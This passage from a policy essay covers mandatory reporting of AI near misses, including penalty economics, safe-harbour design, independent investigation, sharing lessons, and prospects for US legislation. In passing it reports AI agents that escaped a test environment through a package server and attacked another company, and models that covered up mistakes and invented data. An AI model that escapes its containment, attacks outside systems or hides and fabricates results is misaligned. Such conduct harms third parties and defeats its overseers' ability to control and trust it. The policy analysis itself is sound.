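A legal duty to report near misses may not give developers enough financial reason to comply. Suppose a candid report would cost the developer $2 million on average in legal exposure and lost business, and an unreported near miss has a 5% chance of being discovered (these figures are also invented). If the maximum penalty is $1 million, as in California, the expected penalty for not reporting is at most $50,000. A developer that considered only money would stay silent, even if discovery were certain. At a 5% chance of discovery, the penalty would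 have to exceed $40 million to make reporting the less expensive choice. The EU's maximum fines for large companies are well above that, but a regulator would be unlikely to impose the maximum for one missing near-miss report.

Lawmakers can also change the decision by creating a safe harbour, which makes candid reports less risky for developers. Audits, whistleblower protection and better attribution of agents would make unreported near misses more likely to be discovered. Developers have other motives, including a wish to prevent accidents, so the calculation probably overstates how many would stay silent.

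Fear of liability is a poor argument for voluntary channels, because a court can demand a voluntary report just as it can demand a compulsory one, and a company that fears this can decline to write the voluntary report. Nvidia's proposed exchange, SAFE, has this problem. The TinyFish newsletter *What the evidence list actually defines* adds that reports would go to the alliance itself, not to an independent third party.

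### Drawing a safe harbour

The narrowest useful safe harbour would stop a regulator from using a report as evidence against the company that filed it, but the regulator could still penalise the company using evidence from other sources. A wider one would also waive the penalty, as aviation regulators do for pilots who promptly report inadvertent violations. The widest would also protect the company from lawsuits by victims.

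Haykel (2025) examines this last kind in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*. The "carrot" is immunity from liability for companies that accept measures such as outside audits and transparency disclosures. The "stick" is the ordinary lawsuit, which compensates victims and deters carelessness. The "net" is a fund that pays victims quickly without deciding who was at fault. In comments published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, where he works, Haykel suggests combining the three.

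Near misses usually have no victims, so a safe harbour for them can leave victims' rights alone. A workable version might waive regulatory penalties for a developer that:

- reports within a few days of discovering the event, and before a journalist or regulator asks about it
- preserves the logs and lets an investigator read them
- warns anyone whose systems the agent touched
- submits a repair plan and carries it out

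The protection would end if the developer had committed a crime, hidden facts, or allowed the same failure to happen again after reporting it. It would cover the wording of the report but not the underlying logs, so a company could not keep damaging evidence out of court by attaching it to a report.

The hardest part is deciding what counts as an honest mistake. Aviation protects only inadvertent violations, which makes sense for a pilot who misreads a chart. The same standard in AI law would excuse almost everything, because developers hardly ever want their agents to break into other companies. OpenAI did not intend the attack on Hugging Face, but it deliberately switched off safeguards for the test. A better standard is whether the developer took reasonable precautions, given what it was testing and what it already knew.

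The rule about repeated failures could also let a developer off too easily. OpenAI's agents escaped through the same package server in different ways, and staff closed some of the routes between escapes. OpenAI could have described each escape as a new flaw and claimed new protection for it. An investigator might have attributed all the escapes to a single cause, agents with impossible tasks sharing a server that offered a way out. The investigator might then have withdrawn protection after the second escape. A safe harbour that defines causes too narrowly would protect a company each time it reported the same problem.

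GovAI's suggested pilot is sensible because nobody knows how developers would respond. The pilot is also compatible with compulsory reporting, since the penalties would give developers a reason to want the protection.

### Who investigates

The Forum describes incident response as led mainly by the affected developer's technical, legal and security teams. Outside lawyers, forensic experts and contractors may help, and government agencies may join in serious cases. This is a reasonable way to contain an emergency, since the developer knows its own systems and can act quickly. It is less satisfactory for working out causes, because the developer may have contributed to the incident. METR, for instance, disagreed with OpenAI's first explanation of why the agents had attacked.

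The Forum could reply that a compulsory investigation would take staff away from repairs and produce hasty findings. It already warns against deadlines that assume the company has finished its root-cause analysis. Staged reporting would avoid much of this problem by letting the company submit a few facts at first and the analysis weeks later, as in the EU's Code of Practice.

Independent investigation would also require a body to carry it out. In January 2025, the Trump administration cut the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US body that investigated major cybersecurity threats, according to Mother Jones. In 2024, Britain lacked even a system for reporting AI incidents. Shaffer Shane, in *AI incident reporting*, urged the UK government to set one up, noting that authorities in aviation and medicine both collect reports of incidents and investigate them.

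The agency could not properly investigate every report. If a proper investigation takes 400 hours, the 20 events that reached outsiders in the example would require nearly five full-time investigators, and all 200 crossings would require 47. The agency could instead investigate the most serious events and a random sample of the rest. Developers would not know in advance which of their reports the agency would check, so they would have a reason to make all of them accurate.

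### Who sees the lessons

One of the Forum's better points is that other developers may learn nothing from a report to a regulator. California's register, for instance, is closed to them. If a near miss reveals a weakness shared by several companies, their engineers need to hear about it within days, and the Forum's members can at least talk to each other directly.

But that exchange reaches only its six members. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which grades AI companies on safety, found it unclear exactly how the members had implemented and used the agreement.

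Public disclosures reach more people, but companies choose what to disclose. On 16 September OpenAI published six examples of unexpected or concerning behaviour, including models that covered up mistakes and invented data, and promised to report and investigate misalignment in future. Ten days later, Axios published its report of tens of thousands of events. Readers had no way of knowing how typical OpenAI's six examples were. *The Agent Incident Registry*, an analysis of 336 public records, supports this concern. Its researchers concluded that the kind of disclosure explained much of the apparent pattern in outcomes and in how independently the agents had acted. They recommend using such records to design tests, not to estimate how often agents fail. Their employer sells security products for agents, a conflict of interest that they disclose.

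A mandatory register could do better on both counts, but only if someone has the job of turning reports into warnings. It would also have to protect the reports it holds. In *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), 23 experts from universities and industry warned that security reports about AI agents could leak sensitive information and that attackers could target the reporting process. An attacker might, for example, send thousands of false reports to hide a real one. Voluntary exchanges face these risks too, though a single national register would be a more attractive target.

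One answer is to split each report in two. The investigator would receive the full account, including logs and the developer's identity, while other developers would receive a short technical warning and, where possible, a test to run on their own systems. This would meet some of the Forum's demand for usable information while keeping reporting compulsory, though the warning might still reveal which developer had reported.

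### Few countries have stable arrangements

Most governments do not yet have to choose between these designs. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that only six (25%) had relatively stable arrangements for incident reporting and near-miss sharing. Sixteen had them for monitoring risks, and seven for cross-border warnings, case sharing and joint exercises.

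An international group of experts, led from Beijing and Cambridge, based the assessment on public information available by 31 August 2026. The sample contained 13 high-income countries, eight upper-middle-income countries and three with lower incomes. The group scored each country on 22 indicators, one of which covered reporting. For that indicator, it considered whether a country had:

- an official channel for reporting incidents
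- a legal duty to report them
- rules that cover near misses
- arrangements for passing reports to others
- a record of receiving and handling specific incidents
- official responses to incidents listed in public databases

A country counted as having relatively stable arrangements if it reached one of the top two tiers, S or A. Six countries did, but near misses were only one of the six items, so this total does not show how many countries had rules on near misses. Some may have scored well mainly for reporting harm.

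The sample is also a weak guide to the rest of the world. The World Internet Conference chose countries partly for the availability of public information, and it warns against applying the results to other countries. France, Germany and Italy were in the sample, and the Conference used a database of EU law as a source, so the EU AI Act alone could have raised three countries' scores. The scores could not reflect confidential arrangements. The cut-off came before October, when US agencies asked developers to share near misses.

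### The prospects for a US federal duty

Congress has several bills to consider. On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI announced its role in the break-in, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act. Buie-Moltz reports that it combines incident reporting with independent audits and risk-management requirements for advanced AI developers. The same day, representatives from both parties introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to keep the ability to shut down certain powerful systems.

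The midterm elections in November may have improved the chances of a reporting law. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees signs that large majorities in Congress might support mandatory incident reporting to Congress, though he is less sure of this than of support for export controls. He does not say whether this would include near misses. President Trump opposes binding AI regulation and could veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. By Wiblin's count, Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and at least 250 in the House, so even if they all voted together they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives.
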